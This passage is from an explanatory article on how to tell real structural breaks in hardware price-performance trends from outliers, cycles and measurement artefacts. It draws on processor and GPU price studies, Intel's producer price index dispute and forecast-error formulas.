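# Detecting and handling structural breaks in hardware price-performance trends

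## What a structural break in a cost trend is

A structural break is a lasting change in the process behind a series of measurements. In a series of hardware costs, it is usually a lasting change in the yearly rate of decline. The costs of computing, memory and data storage have fallen by a roughly steady percentage a year for decades, and forecasters often extend that trend into the future. This method works as long as the percentage holds.

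A break is harder to recognise than to define. Hardware prices also jump when a disaster stops a factory, rise and fall with the market, and change with sellers' profit margins. Sometimes an analyst has mistakenly compared dissimilar products. After a year or two, any of these may look the same on a chart as a real break.

Econometricians write a structural break as one equation with one set of coefficients up to a break date and another set after it, as Hansen (2012) does in *Structural Breaks*, a set of lectures on forecasting. For a cost trend, the coefficient of most interest is the trend rate, the average yearly change in the logarithm of cost. The variance can also break, in which case prices may keep falling at the old average rate but become more erratic. This need not change the central forecast, as Hansen notes, but it does change the range around it.

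### Measuring the rate of fall

Cost per unit is the number of dollars that buy one unit of performance or capacity. Price-performance is the inverse, the number of units that one dollar buys. A $100 hard drive that holds 4,000 gigabytes has a cost per unit of 2.5 cents per gigabyte and a price-performance of 40 gigabytes per dollar. For processors the unit is usually a rate of arithmetic. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025), for instance, divides the number of 32-bit calculations a chip can do each second by its price in 2024 dollars. (A GPU, or graphics processing unit, does many calculations in parallel, which makes it the standard chip for training AI models.)

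Analysts plot such series on a logarithmic scale, where equal vertical distances stand for equal ratios. If a unit costs $1,000 and its cost halves every two years, it will cost $31 after ten years and 98 cents after twenty. On an ordinary scale, the second decade looks flat along the bottom of the chart, and nobody could see a slowdown in it. On a log scale, every halving takes up the same height, so a steady decline appears as a straight line and a change in its rate appears as a kink.

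Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, write the steady decline as

pₜ = p₀ × e^(μt)

where pₜ is the cost in year t, p₀ the cost at the start and μ the trend rate, which is negative when the product gets cheaper. Taking logarithms gives log pₜ = log p₀ + μt, a line with slope μ. Their data cover dozens of technologies, and computer hardware is among the fastest to improve. They put the trend rate at −0.50 for transistors, −0.45 for DRAM (the working memory of a computer) and −0.58 for hard drives.

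A trend rate of −0.50 means that the cost falls 39% a year, not 50%, because each year multiplies the cost by e^(−0.50), or 0.61. In general, if cost falls by a fraction f each year, the trend rate is ln(1 − f), and the halving time is 0.693 divided by the size of the trend rate. For transistors, the halving time is 1.4 years.

A percentage gain in price-performance corresponds to a smaller percentage fall in cost. The research group Epoch AI estimates that since 2023 the average dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49% more performance each year. This implies that the cost per unit of performance has fallen by about 33% a year (1 − 1/1.49). The doubling time of price-performance equals the halving time of cost, here about 1.7 years, which is one reason to prefer these times to annual percentages when comparing sources.

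| Halving time of cost | Yearly fall | Trend rate | Time to become ten times cheaper | Fall over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 50% | −0.69 | 3.3 years | 1,024-fold |
| 2 years | 29% | −0.35 | 6.6 years | 32-fold |
| 3 years | 21% | −0.23 | 10 years | 10-fold |
| 4 years | 16% | −0.17 | 13.3 years | 5.7-fold |
| 8 years | 8% | −0.09 | 26.6 years | 2.4-fold |

Costs that halve every two years fall 32-fold in a decade. If the halving time lengthens to four years at the start of that decade, they fall only 5.7-fold, and a buyer who budgeted on the old trend can afford less than a fifth of the planned hardware. Yet after the first year, costs are only 19% higher than they would have been on the old trend, a difference well within the range of an ordinary price movement.

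A break in the trend matters to AI forecasters because their forecasts of AI training depend on how much computing a budget buys. Grace (2017), writing for the research group AI Impacts, observed that predictions about AI often assume hardware will keep getting cheaper at its usual rate, and checked whether it was. Computing had been getting ten times cheaper about every four years, but based on the best two sources available, this now seemed to be taking about twelve. Grace was tentative about this conclusion because the records contained many conflicting numbers. Such errors hardly matter in a series that spans ten orders of magnitude (factors of ten), but over a few recent years they can hide a roughly threefold change, equal to two years of progress at the old rate.

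### Five patterns that start alike

Suppose a product costs $1,000 at first and its cost halves every two years. On that trend, it would cost $354 in year 3, but it actually costs $420. The invented series below show five ways the cost could develop from there. The top row is the old trend.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 | Year 6 | Year 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old trend | 707 | 500 | 354 | 250 | 177 | 125 | 88 |
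| Outlier | 707 | 500 | 420 | 250 | 177 | 125 | 88 |
| Level shift | 707 | 500 | 420 | 297 | 210 | 149 | 105 |
| Slope change | 707 | 500 | 420 | 354 | 297 | 250 | 210 |
| Cycle | 707 | 500 | 420 | 297 | 177 | 105 | 74 |
| Gradual slowdown | 707 | 532 | 420 | 347 | 296 | 259 | 233 |

An *outlier* is a single odd value, caused by something like a recording error or a shortage that began and ended within the year. It doesn't justify changing the forecast.

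After a *level shift*, the cost stays 19% above the old trend but still halves every two years, so buyers stay half a year behind the old trend. After a *slope change*, the gap keeps widening. Here the halving time has gone from two years to four, so the excess over the old trend grows from 19% in year 3 to 41% in year 4, and by year 7 the product costs 2.4 times as much as it would have on the old trend. Perron (1989), in *The Great Crash, the Oil Price Shock, and the Unit Root Hypothesis*, allowed for a one-time change of either kind in the trend of an economic series.

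In a *cycle*, the cost runs above the trend line for two years, then below it for two more. The old trend rate still holds on average over the whole cycle, but a forecaster who measures from trough to peak will find a slowdown, and one who measures from peak to trough will find an acceleration.

The *gradual slowdown* has no break date. The yearly fall shrinks from 29% to 25%, then 21%, and so on down to 10%. Fitting a model with one break to such a series will still produce a date, but the date will mean little.

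All of these rows show $420 in year 3. The level shift and the cycle are still identical in year 4, and the slope change and the gradual slowdown stay within about 2% of each other through year 5. Real series are much noisier. By Farmer and Lafond's figures, the typical yearly swing in transistor costs around their trend is larger than the entire surprise in the example.

Several of these patterns are mathematically indistinguishable when the shock falls on the last observation in a series. Chen and Liu (1993), in *Joint Estimation of Model Parameters and Outlier Effects in Time Series*, describe a family of disturbances in which a fixed fraction of a shock carries over from each period to the next. A fraction of zero gives a one-off outlier, a fraction of one gives a level shift, and anything in between gives a temporary change that fades. Until later observations are available, the estimated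 size of the shock is the same whichever type the analyst assumes, so no calculation on the series alone can tell the types apart. In a companion article, *Forecasting time series with outliers*, Chen and Liu (1993) found that there may still be too little information when the shock is near the end of the series, and used this to justify combining statistical forecasts with judgement. For hardware, that judgement mostly involves finding out why the price moved.

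Epoch AI's chip figures include a recent example of a misleading short window. From 2023 to mid-2024, the performance per dollar of the AI chips sold rose by only 6% a year, which implies a doubling time of about twelve years. A forecaster in the summer of 2024 could have concluded that the slope had changed. Buyers then moved to Nvidia's new Blackwell generation, and price-performance began to grow at roughly 100% a year. The flat stretch was the gap between two product generations. Even the average of 49% a year for the full three years comes from a short record dominated by one such transition, and Epoch AI's 90% confidence interval is 36% to 66%.

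### One price shock in two models

Whether a surprise needs explaining at all depends on how costs behave in ordinary years. Farmer and Lafond set out two possibilities, writing yₜ for the logarithm of cost in year t. In a *trend-stationary model* the cost fluctuates around a fixed line:

yₜ = y₀ + μt + eₜ

The noise eₜ belongs to its own year and has no effect on any other. In a *random walk with drift*, each year starts from wherever the last one ended:

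yₜ = yₜ₋₁ + μ + nₜ

If costs are trend-stationary, the $420 cost does not shift the trend line, and the best forecast for year 4 is $250. That requires a 40% fall in a single year, after which costs resume their usual 29% annual decline and reach $88 in year 7. If costs follow a random walk, the forecast starts from $420 and applies the usual 29% fall each year, giving $297 for year 4 and $105 for year 7. Costs are then not expected to return to the old line.

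These two forecasts correspond to the outlier and level-shift rows of the table. In a random walk, every year's noise is a small level shift, so a level shift only deserves attention when it is large compared with the usual noise. In a trend-stationary series, a level shift of any size is a structural break. A change in slope (a new value of μ) is a structural break in both kinds of series.

The choice also affects how often a forecaster will think the slope has changed. Applying the random walk equation year after year gives

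yₜ = y₀ + μt + (n₁ + n₂ + … + nₜ)

so shocks pile up. Three or four bad years in a row can carry the cost well above its original line and leave it there, although μ never moved. On a chart this looks very like a slowdown, and someone who believes in a fixed line will report one. The opposite mistake is to assume a random walk when costs really do return to a line, which carries a passing price spike into every future year of the forecast. Accumulating shocks also mean that forecast errors grow with the horizon even when the forecaster knows the trend rate exactly, at a pace for which Farmer and Lafond derive a formula.

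Statisticians can choose between the models with unit root tests, but these need long records. Farmer and Lafond judged most of their series, many of which have only 15 or 20 yearly points, much too short for the tests to be effective. They favoured the random walk because it was more accurate on average in forecasts made as if from past dates, especially over short periods. That makes it a sensible default for hardware, but the result is an average over many technologies and can't be used to predict whether the price of a particular memory chip will come back down after a particular shortage.

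### False alarms and missed breaks

To check for a slope change, a forecaster compares the average yearly change since the suspected break with the average before it. An average over a few noisy years is uncertain, and its *standard error* is the typical distance between the estimate and the true value if the same years were repeated with new shocks. When the shocks are independent, the standard error of an average over n years is K/√n, where K, the volatility, is the standard deviation of yearly changes in log cost around the trend rate. Farmer and Lafond estimate K at 0.24 for transistors, so the standard error is 0.12 with four years of data and 0.06 with sixteen.

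Suppose the halving time of such a product goes from two years to four. The trend rate moves from −0.347 to −0.173, a change of 0.173. If the four years after the break average exactly the new rate, the difference from the old rate is about 1.4 standard errors. The *P value* is the probability of a difference at least this large if the trend had not changed and every other assumption in the calculation were true. Here it is about 0.15. By convention, a result has *statistical significance* when the P value is 0.05 or less, which requires a difference of roughly two standard errors. This break would therefore not be statistically significant, even though it is real and expensive.

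A *false alarm* is a significant result when no break has occurred. With the cut-off at 0.05, a forecaster who tests twenty unbroken series should expect about one false alarm. *Power* is the chance of a significant result when a break of a given size has occurred. In the transistor example, assuming the old trend rate is known and the shocks are normally distributed, power is about 30% after four years and 82% after sixteen. By then, a forecast based on the old trend would be wrong by a factor of 16. Raising the cut-off detects breaks sooner but produces more false alarms. Hansen warns that the usual tests for a break at an unknown date have low power near the end of the data, the period that matters most to a forecaster.

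A non-significant result is therefore poor evidence that the old trend still holds. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) lists this mistaken inference among 25 common misreadings and gives the example of two trials that both find a difference of exactly 3. The P value is 0.13 in the trial with a standard error of 2 and 0.003 in the trial with a standard error of 1, so only the second result is "significant". An identical slowdown could likewise be statistically significant for a product with steady prices but not for DRAM, where K is 0.38.

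The P value is calculated by assuming that the trend is unbroken and that the rest of the model is correct, so it is not the probability that the trend is unbroken. Greenland and colleagues stress that a small P value does not show which assumption failed. The assumptions include that nobody picked the series because it already looked odd, and that the prices describe comparable products from one year to the next.

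## How the choice of prices and products can produce a false break

Hardware makers keep replacing their products, so a long price series has to join the prices of different chips or drives. The analyst who builds the series decides which products to include, whose prices to use and how to measure performance. If any of these choices changes partway through, the measured rate of improvement can change even if the actual rate doesn't. The same can happen when the analyst's method stays fixed but sellers change their habits. Analysts therefore have to check the data for such changes before testing for a break.

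### Prices, performance and inflation

The same hardware can have several prices. The maker publishes a *list price*. Shops and resellers charge a *street price*, which moves with supply and demand. Large buyers negotiate *contract prices* that they seldom disclose, and customers who need a chip for only a few hours or weeks pay a *rental price*. List prices are the easiest to collect, but the gap between them and what buyers pay can change. If the typical discount grows from 10% to 30% over four years, a series of list prices understates the annual price decline by about six percentage points over that period.

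Measuring performance leaves more room for error, because processors handle numbers in several formats, from 64 bits down to 4, and run at a different speed in each. AI programs can use the short formats, while scientific work often needs 64 bits. AI Impacts' *2017 trend in the cost of computing* (2017) collected launch prices and peak speeds for GPUs and found that 64-bit performance per dollar had not improved in five years and had become markedly worse. On a chart this would look like a collapse. AI Impacts guessed that makers were giving up 64-bit speed to gain 32-bit speed, and disregarded the 64-bit figures.

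Later data support that guess. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, found that 16-bit speed doubled every 1.43 years and 32-bit speed every 1.67 years, while 64-bit speed took between 2.05 and 3.79 years. (These are speeds alone. Release prices also rose, doubling about every five years, so performance per dollar improved more slowly.)

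Switching number formats partway through a series causes the opposite error. "Huang's law", named after Nvidia's chief executive, is the claim that GPUs improve 25-fold every five years. Del Sozzo and colleagues object that this trend mixes formats from 16 bits down to 4, which nearly doubles the apparent rate of progress. A chip can typically do twice as many operations per second when each number has half as many bits. Each switch to a shorter format therefore adds a one-time gain, and makers will run out of shorter formats.

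Epoch AI's current series allows for this by multiplying a chip's peak operations per second by the number of bits in the format. A chip that can do 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations or 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second gets the same score for both, 16,000 trillion bit-operations. The score still comes from a specification sheet, and real programs run slower. A constant shortfall, which AI Impacts assumed, would not affect the trend, but the shortfall may vary. Nvidia's memory bandwidth, the rate at which data reach the chip, doubled only every 3.3 to 3.4 years in the study by Del Sozzo and colleagues. Programs that spend their time waiting for data have improved much more slowly than peak speeds have.

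Adjusting for inflation usually matters less, but over a few years it can be enough to produce a false break. Epoch AI's growth rate for AI chips is 49% a year in constant dollars and 45% in ordinary dollars. Suppose the dollar cost of a unit falls a steady 20% a year while general inflation rises from 2% to 8%. The inflation-adjusted fall then goes from 22% to 26% a year, an acceleration caused entirely by inflation. Our World in Data adjusts with US consumer prices because there is no comprehensive index for AI goods and services, and it reasons that consumer prices capture what else the money could have bought. The unadjusted series is more useful to a forecaster whose budget is fixed in dollars.

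### Intel's price lists and the producer price index

Economists have argued for years over one suspected false break, in the price of microprocessors. The microprocessor component of the US Producer Price Index (PPI), which tracks the prices manufacturers receive, fell by an average of 38% a year from 2000 to 2009 but by only 4% a year from 2010 to 2014. In log terms, the trend rate changed from −0.48 to −0.04, a change that almost any test would detect.

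The PPI for microprocessors was then a *matched-model index*, which tracks the price of each product from one period to the next and averages the changes. Because the index never compares two different products, nobody has to judge which is better. However, it reflects improvements in quality only if the market forces down the prices of old products when better ones appear.

Suppose Intel sells a chip for $300 and then launches one that is 40% faster at the same price. If Intel also cuts the old chip to $214, so that both offer the same performance per dollar, a matched-model index falls by 29%, matching the fall in the price of a unit of performance. If Intel leaves the old chip at $300, the index does not move, even though buyers of the new chip get the same improvement.

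Intel became less likely to cut the posted price of a desktop processor soon after launch. Byrne, Oliner and Sichel (2017), in *How Fast Are Semiconductor Prices Falling?*, found that Intel cut the posted price within four quarters for all of the desktop processors it launched in 2000 and 2001, about 60% of those launched from 2004 to 2009, and about 20% of those launched from 2010 to 2012. These figures suggest a gradual change with a second large step around 2010, when the PPI also nearly stopped falling, although accounts of the dispute often date the change to 2006.

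*Hedonic Price Indexes under Static Pricing* (Adams and Sawyer, 2024) describes how Intel listed its i3-2100 processor at $120 from its launch in early 2011 until early 2013, then replaced it with the i3-3210, which was slightly faster, drew less power and cost $117. A strict matched-model index misses both the $3 saving and the improvement, because both occurred between one product and the next. If no product changes price during its life, such an index stays flat.

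Nobody outside Intel knows why the posted prices stopped falling. Byrne and colleagues offer two explanations, and the matched-model index is misleading under both. Intel may have kept its actual prices steady, in which case sales of the older chips presumably fell as those chips became poor value. Or it may have given large customers growing discounts that never appeared on the price list.

Their alternative was a *hedonic index*, which uses regression to compare different products after allowing for quality. For each pair of neighbouring years they fitted

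ln P = a + b ln S + dD

where P is a chip's price, S its score on a set of standard test programs known as SPEC, and D is 0 in the first year and 1 in the second. The coefficient b measures how much more buyers pay for a faster chip. The coefficient d is the change in log price between the two years for a chip of given speed, and linking the values of d from successive pairs of years gives the index. To limit the damage from stale list prices, their preferred version uses only the first four quarters of each chip's life.

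| Average yearly change in price | 2000–04 | 2004–09 | 2009–13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPI (matched-model) | −48% | −26% | −6% |
| Hedonic, SPEC score, first four quarters (preferred) | −42% | −46% | −42% |
| Hedonic, SPEC score, all quarters | −40% | −42% | −27% |
| Hedonic, technical characteristics, first four quarters | −41% | −18% | −14% |

The preferred index shows no slowdown, but the index in the last row, also calculated by Byrne and colleagues, shows a large one. It uses a regression to adjust for quality, measured by technical characteristics such as clock speed (the number of cycles a processor completes each second), the number of cores and power use. Clock speed stopped rising after 2004 because chips became too hot, but Intel kept raising performance by other means. Byrne and colleagues reject the index because they think the regression misses those gains.

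### Whether processor prices slowed anyway

Flamm (2021), in *Measuring Moore's Law*, reached the opposite conclusion from the same price lists. He ran a hedonic regression on each of 162 pairs of successive price sheets, controlling for many characteristics, including a separate term for each chip architecture. By this measure, prices fell 49.6% a year from the end of 2001 to April 2004, then 9.6% a year until the start of 2006 and 35.4% a year over the next three years. From late 2010 to July 2014, they fell only 3.5% a year.

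Flamm's main objection to the rival index is that it omits too many chip characteristics. These affect a chip's production cost as well as its speed, so two chips with the same SPEC score can reasonably differ in price. To show how large the resulting error could be, Flamm simulated a market in which the price of a chip of given quality fell by exactly $10. Regressions with a full set of characteristics recovered the $10 fall, while a regression on speed alone estimated a fall of $75. Because Flamm chose the numbers, the simulation proves only that the error is possible.

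Flamm also looked for the hidden discounts in retail prices, which might have drifted away from Intel's list prices if its real prices had. Monthly data on 163 processors from 2000 to 2010 showed no significant change after 2006 in the relation between retail and list prices (P = 0.49). This evidence is limited because Intel could discount to large computer makers while shops kept paying the list price, as Byrne and colleagues had already pointed out, and because the retail data stop in 2010, just as posted prices became nearly fixed.

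Flamm's preferred index also has a weakness. The regression's separate term for each new architecture absorbs any advantage it has over older chips with the same measured characteristics. The time coefficient then depends on price changes within architectures that were on sale in both periods. If Intel keeps those prices constant, the index will stay nearly flat for much the same reason as the PPI. From 2010 to 2014, it fell almost as slowly as Flamm's own matched-model index (3.5% a year compared with 2.3%).

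In *A new approach for quality-adjusting PPI microprocessors*, Sawyer and So (2018), two economists at the agency that compiles the PPI, first reproduced the result of Byrne and colleagues for 2009 to 2013, estimating that quality-adjusted prices fell 45% a year. They then changed the measure of quality. Byrne and colleagues' base case used the SPEC "speed" score, which reflects little of the benefit of extra cores. Three Intel chips with two, four and eight cores all had speed scores between 71 and 73, but sold for $117, $339 and $999. With SPEC's "rate" score, which tests many tasks at once, the estimated fall shrank to 30% a year. With nine measures of quality together, it shrank to 9%.

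Sawyer and So also ran all 512 possible combinations of the nine measures. The average fall was 14% a year, and the model using only the speed score gave the steepest fall. That average is not a best estimate, because many of the models are poor. The nine-measure model oddly implies that buyers pay less for a higher speed score, a common result of including several overlapping measures. Still, the exercise shows that the finding of no slowdown depends on one particular specification.

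The value of b helps explain why. In the regressions of Byrne and colleagues, b was close to 1 for the comparisons between 2000 and 2003, and between 2 and 4 after that. When b is 1, the index measures the cost per unit of performance. When b is 2.6, a typical later value, a 29% gain in speed at an unchanged price counts as a 48% fall in price, although a unit of speed has become only 22% cheaper. Speed gains did slow in their data, from 60% a year in the 1990s to 41% in 2000–04 and 29% in 2004–13, but the rise in b offset much of that slowdown. A high b may correctly describe what buyers pay for the fastest chips, but the 42% figure is the wrong one for a forecaster who wants to know how much computing a dollar buys.

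A rougher calculation uses no regression. Adams and Sawyer report that Intel processors priced between $200 and $299 had an average score of 3,484 on the PassMark speed test at the start of 2009 and 11,221 at the end of 2019. Scores rose 3.2-fold in under eleven years at roughly the same price, so the cost per unit of performance fell about 10% a year.

The evidence points to a real slowdown that the PPI exaggerated. Estimates of the annual price decline around 2010, except the preferred index of Byrne and colleagues, are far below the 40% to 50% of the early 2000s, and most are above the PPI's 4% to 6%. How much of the slowdown came from manufacturing and how much from Intel's profit margins is a separate question. The Bureau of Labor Statistics, which compiles the PPI, has since adopted a hedonic model for desktop processors and planned to re-estimate it every quarter.

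### Older estimates for GPUs

Researchers have disagreed about which GPUs to count. Grace's suspicion that computing was getting cheaper more slowly came from work at AI Impacts. In 2017, AI Impacts looked for the cheapest hardware on the market and found that its performance per dollar was growing tenfold every 10 to 16 years. Five years later, Epoch AI studied 470 GPU models released between 2006 and 2021 and found that performance per dollar doubled every 2.46 years, which is a tenfold increase in about eight years.

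| Study and sample | Doubling time (years) | Tenfold gain (years) |
|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, best value by peak speed | 3.0–4.8 | 10–16 |
| AI Impacts, near-best value on PassMark | 3.7 | 12 |
| Epoch AI, all 470 GPUs | 2.46 | 8.2 |
| Epoch AI, best value in each month (57 GPUs) | 2.95 | 9.8 |
| Epoch AI, GPUs used in AI research (26 GPUs) | 2.07 | 6.9 |

Much of the disagreement comes from comparing the best chips with all chips. When Epoch AI kept only the GPU with the highest performance per dollar in each month, the time for a tenfold improvement lengthened to 9.8 years, with a 95% confidence interval of 8.5 to 11.7, which overlaps the AI Impacts range. The trend through all 470 GPUs is steeper because ordinary GPUs were catching up with the best ones. Both samples are valid, but the trend in the best GPUs applies to buyers who can choose any chip, not to what typical buyers get.

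Some of the remaining difference comes from method. AI Impacts read its first estimate off a chart of launch prices, and estimated that performance per dollar had grown by between half an order of magnitude in eight years and a full order of magnitude in ten. Its second estimate used archived copies of a web page listing the best-value GPUs, published by the benchmarking company PassMark. Each copy showed prices from the day it was archived, so the list could include old cards at reduced prices. AI Impacts used the 95th percentile because it distrusted the very top entries, which appeared and disappeared in a way that real progress would not.

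Estimates based on small samples of record-holders are also unstable. Epoch AI cites a 2019 analysis by Bergal that put the doubling time at 4.4 years for 32-bit arithmetic and 1.8 years for one kind of 16-bit arithmetic. Epoch AI suspected that the 1.8-year figure was so low because it was based on only nine GPUs. The faster progress of GPUs used in AI research could also be due to laboratories growing richer and buying better chips.

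None of this is evidence of a break in GPU progress. AI Impacts saw no sign of slowing in its data from 2011 to 2017. The apparent slowdown came from comparing those years with the older four-year trend, which other people had measured on other machines. AI Impacts noted that the difference in measures might explain the difference in rates. Finding a break at 2011 would require a single series that covers the years before and after it.

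### What the average AI chip buyer gets

Epoch AI's 2026 series drops the question of which chips to pick and weights every chip by its sales. For each quarter it calculates

performance per dollar = Σ(performanceᵢ × unitsᵢ) ÷ Σ(priceᵢ × unitsᵢ)

where i runs over 24 types of AI chip. The top line is all the computing power sold in the quarter and the bottom line is all the money spent on it. The result equals the average of the chips' individual figures, weighted by each chip's share of spending. The growth rate of 49% a year comes from a line fitted to the logarithms of the 12 quarterly values, which smooths over the nearly flat stretch to mid-2024 and the yearly doubling after it.

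The mid-2024 kink does not reflect a change in the chips themselves. This example uses only two Nvidia product lines: the older H100 and H200, which Epoch AI counts as one, and the GB200 from the Blackwell generation that followed. Performance per dollar is relative to an H100 at its 2025 price.

| | Q3 2024: spending | Q3 2024: performance per dollar | Q1 2025: spending | Q1 2025: performance per dollar |
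|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100/H200 | $22.96 billion | 0.90 | $8.71 billion | 0.98 |
| GB200 | none | – | $19.76 billion | 1.73 |
| Both together | $22.96 billion | 0.90 | $28.47 billion | 1.50 |

The average for early 2025 is (0.98 × 8.71 + 1.73 × 19.76) ÷ 28.47, or 1.50. It rose 67% in two quarters, while the H100 line improved by only 9%. Of the total gain of 0.60, about 0.58 came from buyers switching to the GB200 and 0.02 from better value in the older chips. Analysts call this a *mix effect*. Buyers did get more computing for their money, but the timing of the gain depended on when Nvidia could ship the new chips in volume. A forecaster who mistakes the gain for a faster rate of invention will project the effect of one product launch forward as a trend.

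Even the 9% comes mostly from an assumption about price. Epoch AI prices the H100 line at $28,000 in 2024 and $26,000 in 2025, which alone raises performance per dollar by 8%. It gives every other chip a single price for as long as the chip is on sale, so that chip's performance per dollar changes only with the inflation adjustment. A matched-model index built from these prices would be almost flat, as the PPI was for Intel's processors, and would miss almost all of the gain. The sales-weighted average captures the gain but makes it look like a burst.

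The fitted rate of 49% also depends on the method. The average was about 2.5 times as high at the end of 2025 as in early 2023, which is growth of about 40% a year when calculated from those two quarters alone. Growth was already slowing by then. Epoch AI's figures imply that the average over all chips rose less than 3% between the third and fourth quarters of 2025, when the newest Nvidia chips already dominated spending. If the average stays flat until the next generation ships, it will have repeated the pattern of 2023–24.

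A shift in spending between chips can also produce a false break, because Epoch AI prices them in two ways. For Nvidia's chips it uses what customers pay, which includes Nvidia's profit. Google and Amazon design chips for their own data centres, so for those it uses what the companies pay their manufacturing partners. This is one reason Google's TPU v6e scored 5.84 in late 2025 and the GB200 only 1.75. If a tenth of the money spent on GB200s had gone to the TPU instead, the average for the two would have risen by 23% without any change in either chip.

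### Street prices and rents

A series that uses one price per chip can't show a shortage. During the cryptocurrency booms of 2017–18 and 2020–22, miners competed with other buyers for graphics cards, and many cards sold well above their list prices. Suppose that cost per unit of performance at list prices falls 20% a year, and that a shortage raises street prices to twice list prices by the end of the first year but is over by the end of the second. At street prices, the cost rises 60% in the first year and falls 60% in the second, which brings it back to the cost at list prices. As in a market cycle, the measured trend in street prices depends on whether the record starts or ends at the peak. List prices avoid this problem, but they don't show what people had to pay during the boom.

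Street prices may also exaggerate the price swings that large buyers face. According to Flamm, when chips are scarce, computer makers that can't get enough under contract buy from distributors and shops, which raises prices there. In a slump, they sell their surplus through the same channels, which lowers prices. Contract and street prices stay linked in the long run, but yearly prices can swing more for small buyers than for large ones.

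Rental prices can also change when the hardware does not. Spread over four years of continuous use, a $30,000 chip costs its owner 86 cents an hour before electricity and staff. If owners come to expect five years of use, that falls to 68 cents, a 20% drop even though the chip has not changed. If they expect four years but a third of the hours go unsold, the cost per hour sold rises to $1.28. In a shortage, owners can charge far more than their costs, and an old chip may rent for more than it did a year earlier.

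Rents and purchase prices can follow different trends for years. AI Impacts found that the hourly price of one large cloud server on a three-year contract nearly halved in two and a half years, from $1.17 in about April 2015 to $0.62 in October 2017, while the best purchased hardware was taking three to five years to halve in cost. AI Impacts had also estimated that computing in the cloud cost around a hundred times as much in 2015 as other forms of computing, so a series that switched from one to the other would have had an enormous level shift as well as a change in trend. Epoch AI's sales-weighted series and Our World in Data's series cover only purchases. A jump or slump in GPU rents during 2025 or 2026 would not appear in either, so someone who budgets for rented computing needs a separate series of rents for the same chip on the same contract terms.

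### Checks to run before any test

Most of these checks take less time than the tests they precede.

- Record the source, price type, performance measure and inflation adjustment for every data point, and mark each date on which any of them changes. A suspected break on or near one of those dates is suspect for that reason alone. The Federal Reserve's index of microprocessor prices, as Byrne and colleagues describe it, follows matched models through 2006 and a hedonic index afterwards, so a kink there in 2006 could come entirely from the method.
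- Where two series meet, compare them over several years that both cover. If their trend rates differ in the shared years, joining them will create a slope change at the seam. Rescaling one to meet the other removes the jump in level but leaves the kink.
- Count how often sellers change the price of an existing product. If that share falls sharply, as Intel's did, stop relying on a matched-model index from that point.
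- Calculate the trend for the best available product and for the average purchase. If only the average has a kink, hold each product's share of spending fixed and see whether the kink remains.
- Repeat the calculation with another reasonable measure of performance, ideally the speed of a program that the forecast is about. In a hedonic index, also check whether the value placed on performance has changed.
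- Compare list prices with at least one record of what buyers paid, even if it covers only a few products. A gap that widens steadily distorts the trend rate, and a gap that opens and closes suggests a shortage or a glut.
- Move the start and end dates by a year in each direction, or by a full product generation if that is longer. A kink that vanishes when one launch drops out of the sample says more about the launch than about the trend.

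An analyst should choose the main series before seeing the test results, and report the alternatives alongside it. Four kinds of price, three number formats and two ways of choosing products already give 24 possible series, so a false break in one of them would not be surprising.

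## How much a cost series varies when its trend has not changed

Prices that pass these checks still move from year to year for reasons unrelated to the trend. Before calling a movement a break, a forecaster needs to know how much prices ordinarily vary. Farmer and Lafond derived a formula for this variation from the random walk with drift and compared it with thousands of forecasts for past years. The formula gives a *prediction interval*, a range that should contain the future cost with a stated probability, usually 95%. These intervals are very wide for computer hardware.

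### Where forecast errors come from

The simplest version of the random walk assumes that the yearly shocks are independent and normally distributed, with mean zero and standard deviation K. The forecaster has to estimate K and the trend rate μ from an *estimation window* of m past yearly changes, which takes m + 1 years of prices.

The estimated trend rate, written μ̂, is the average of those changes. When the changes are added up, every price between the first and the last cancels out, leaving

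μ̂ = (yₜ − yₜ₋ₘ) ÷ m

The estimate therefore depends only on the first and last prices in the window. If the window starts during a glut and ends during a shortage, the estimated decline will be too slow, no matter how many ordinary years are in between.

The forecast for τ years ahead starts from the latest log cost and adds μ̂τ. What actually happens is the latest log cost plus μτ plus τ new shocks. Subtracting the forecast from the outcome gives the error:

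error = τ(μ − μ̂) + (nₜ₊₁ + nₜ₊₂ + … + nₜ₊τ)

The new shocks each have a variance of K², and the variances of independent shocks add up, so together they contribute τK². The estimated trend rate has a variance of K²/m. The forecast multiplies any mistake in it by τ, which multiplies the variance by τ² and makes the contribution K²τ²/m. Mistakes in the trend rate come from past shocks, which are independent of future ones, so the total is

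variance of error = K²(τ + τ²/m)

A forecast based on five past changes has a variance of 1.2K² at one year ahead, most of it from the coming year's shock. At 20 years ahead the variance is 100K², of which 80K² comes from not knowing the trend rate. A longer window reduces that part. With 36 past changes, the variance at 20 years is 31K², and more data cannot bring it below 20K².

K is also an estimate, and a short window may by chance contain unusually calm years. To allow for this, Farmer and Lafond replace the normal distribution with the *Student t distribution*, which has a similar bell shape but gives large errors a higher probability. If K were known, a 95% interval would extend 1.96 standard errors on either side of the forecast. It extends 2.03 when K is estimated from 36 changes and 2.78 when it is estimated from five.

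### Shocks that carry over

A year in which costs fall less than usual is often followed by another. This pattern is called *autocorrelation*, and one cause is the way analysts record prices. If a yearly figure is an average over twelve months, a price rise in October barely affects that year's figure but has its full effect on the next. Farmer and Lafond allow for carry-over by writing the yearly change as

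yₜ − yₜ₋₁ = μ + vₜ + θvₜ₋₁

where vₜ is the new shock and θ is the fraction of the previous year's shock that arrives a year late. They leave the central forecast as it was, because taking θ into account reduced errors by only a few percent. The interval changes more. For long horizons and long windows, Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, give a simple approximation, which is to multiply the earlier variance by (1 + θ)² ÷ (1 + θ²). At θ = 0.63, the value that best fitted Farmer and Lafond's forecast errors, this nearly doubles the variance. The interval for one year ahead hardly changes, because K already measures the size of one-year movements.

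### Testing the formula on past forecasts

Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies, mostly from a Santa Fe Institute database, and kept the 53 whose costs had fallen significantly at a lenient P-value cut-off of 0.10. For each technology they made *hindcasts*, which are forecasts made as if from a past date and checked against what followed. They took six consecutive years of prices, estimated μ and K from the five yearly changes, and forecast every later year in the record. Then they moved the window forward a year and repeated the process. This gave 8,212 possible hindcasts, and the main tests used the 6,391 with horizons of 20 years or less.

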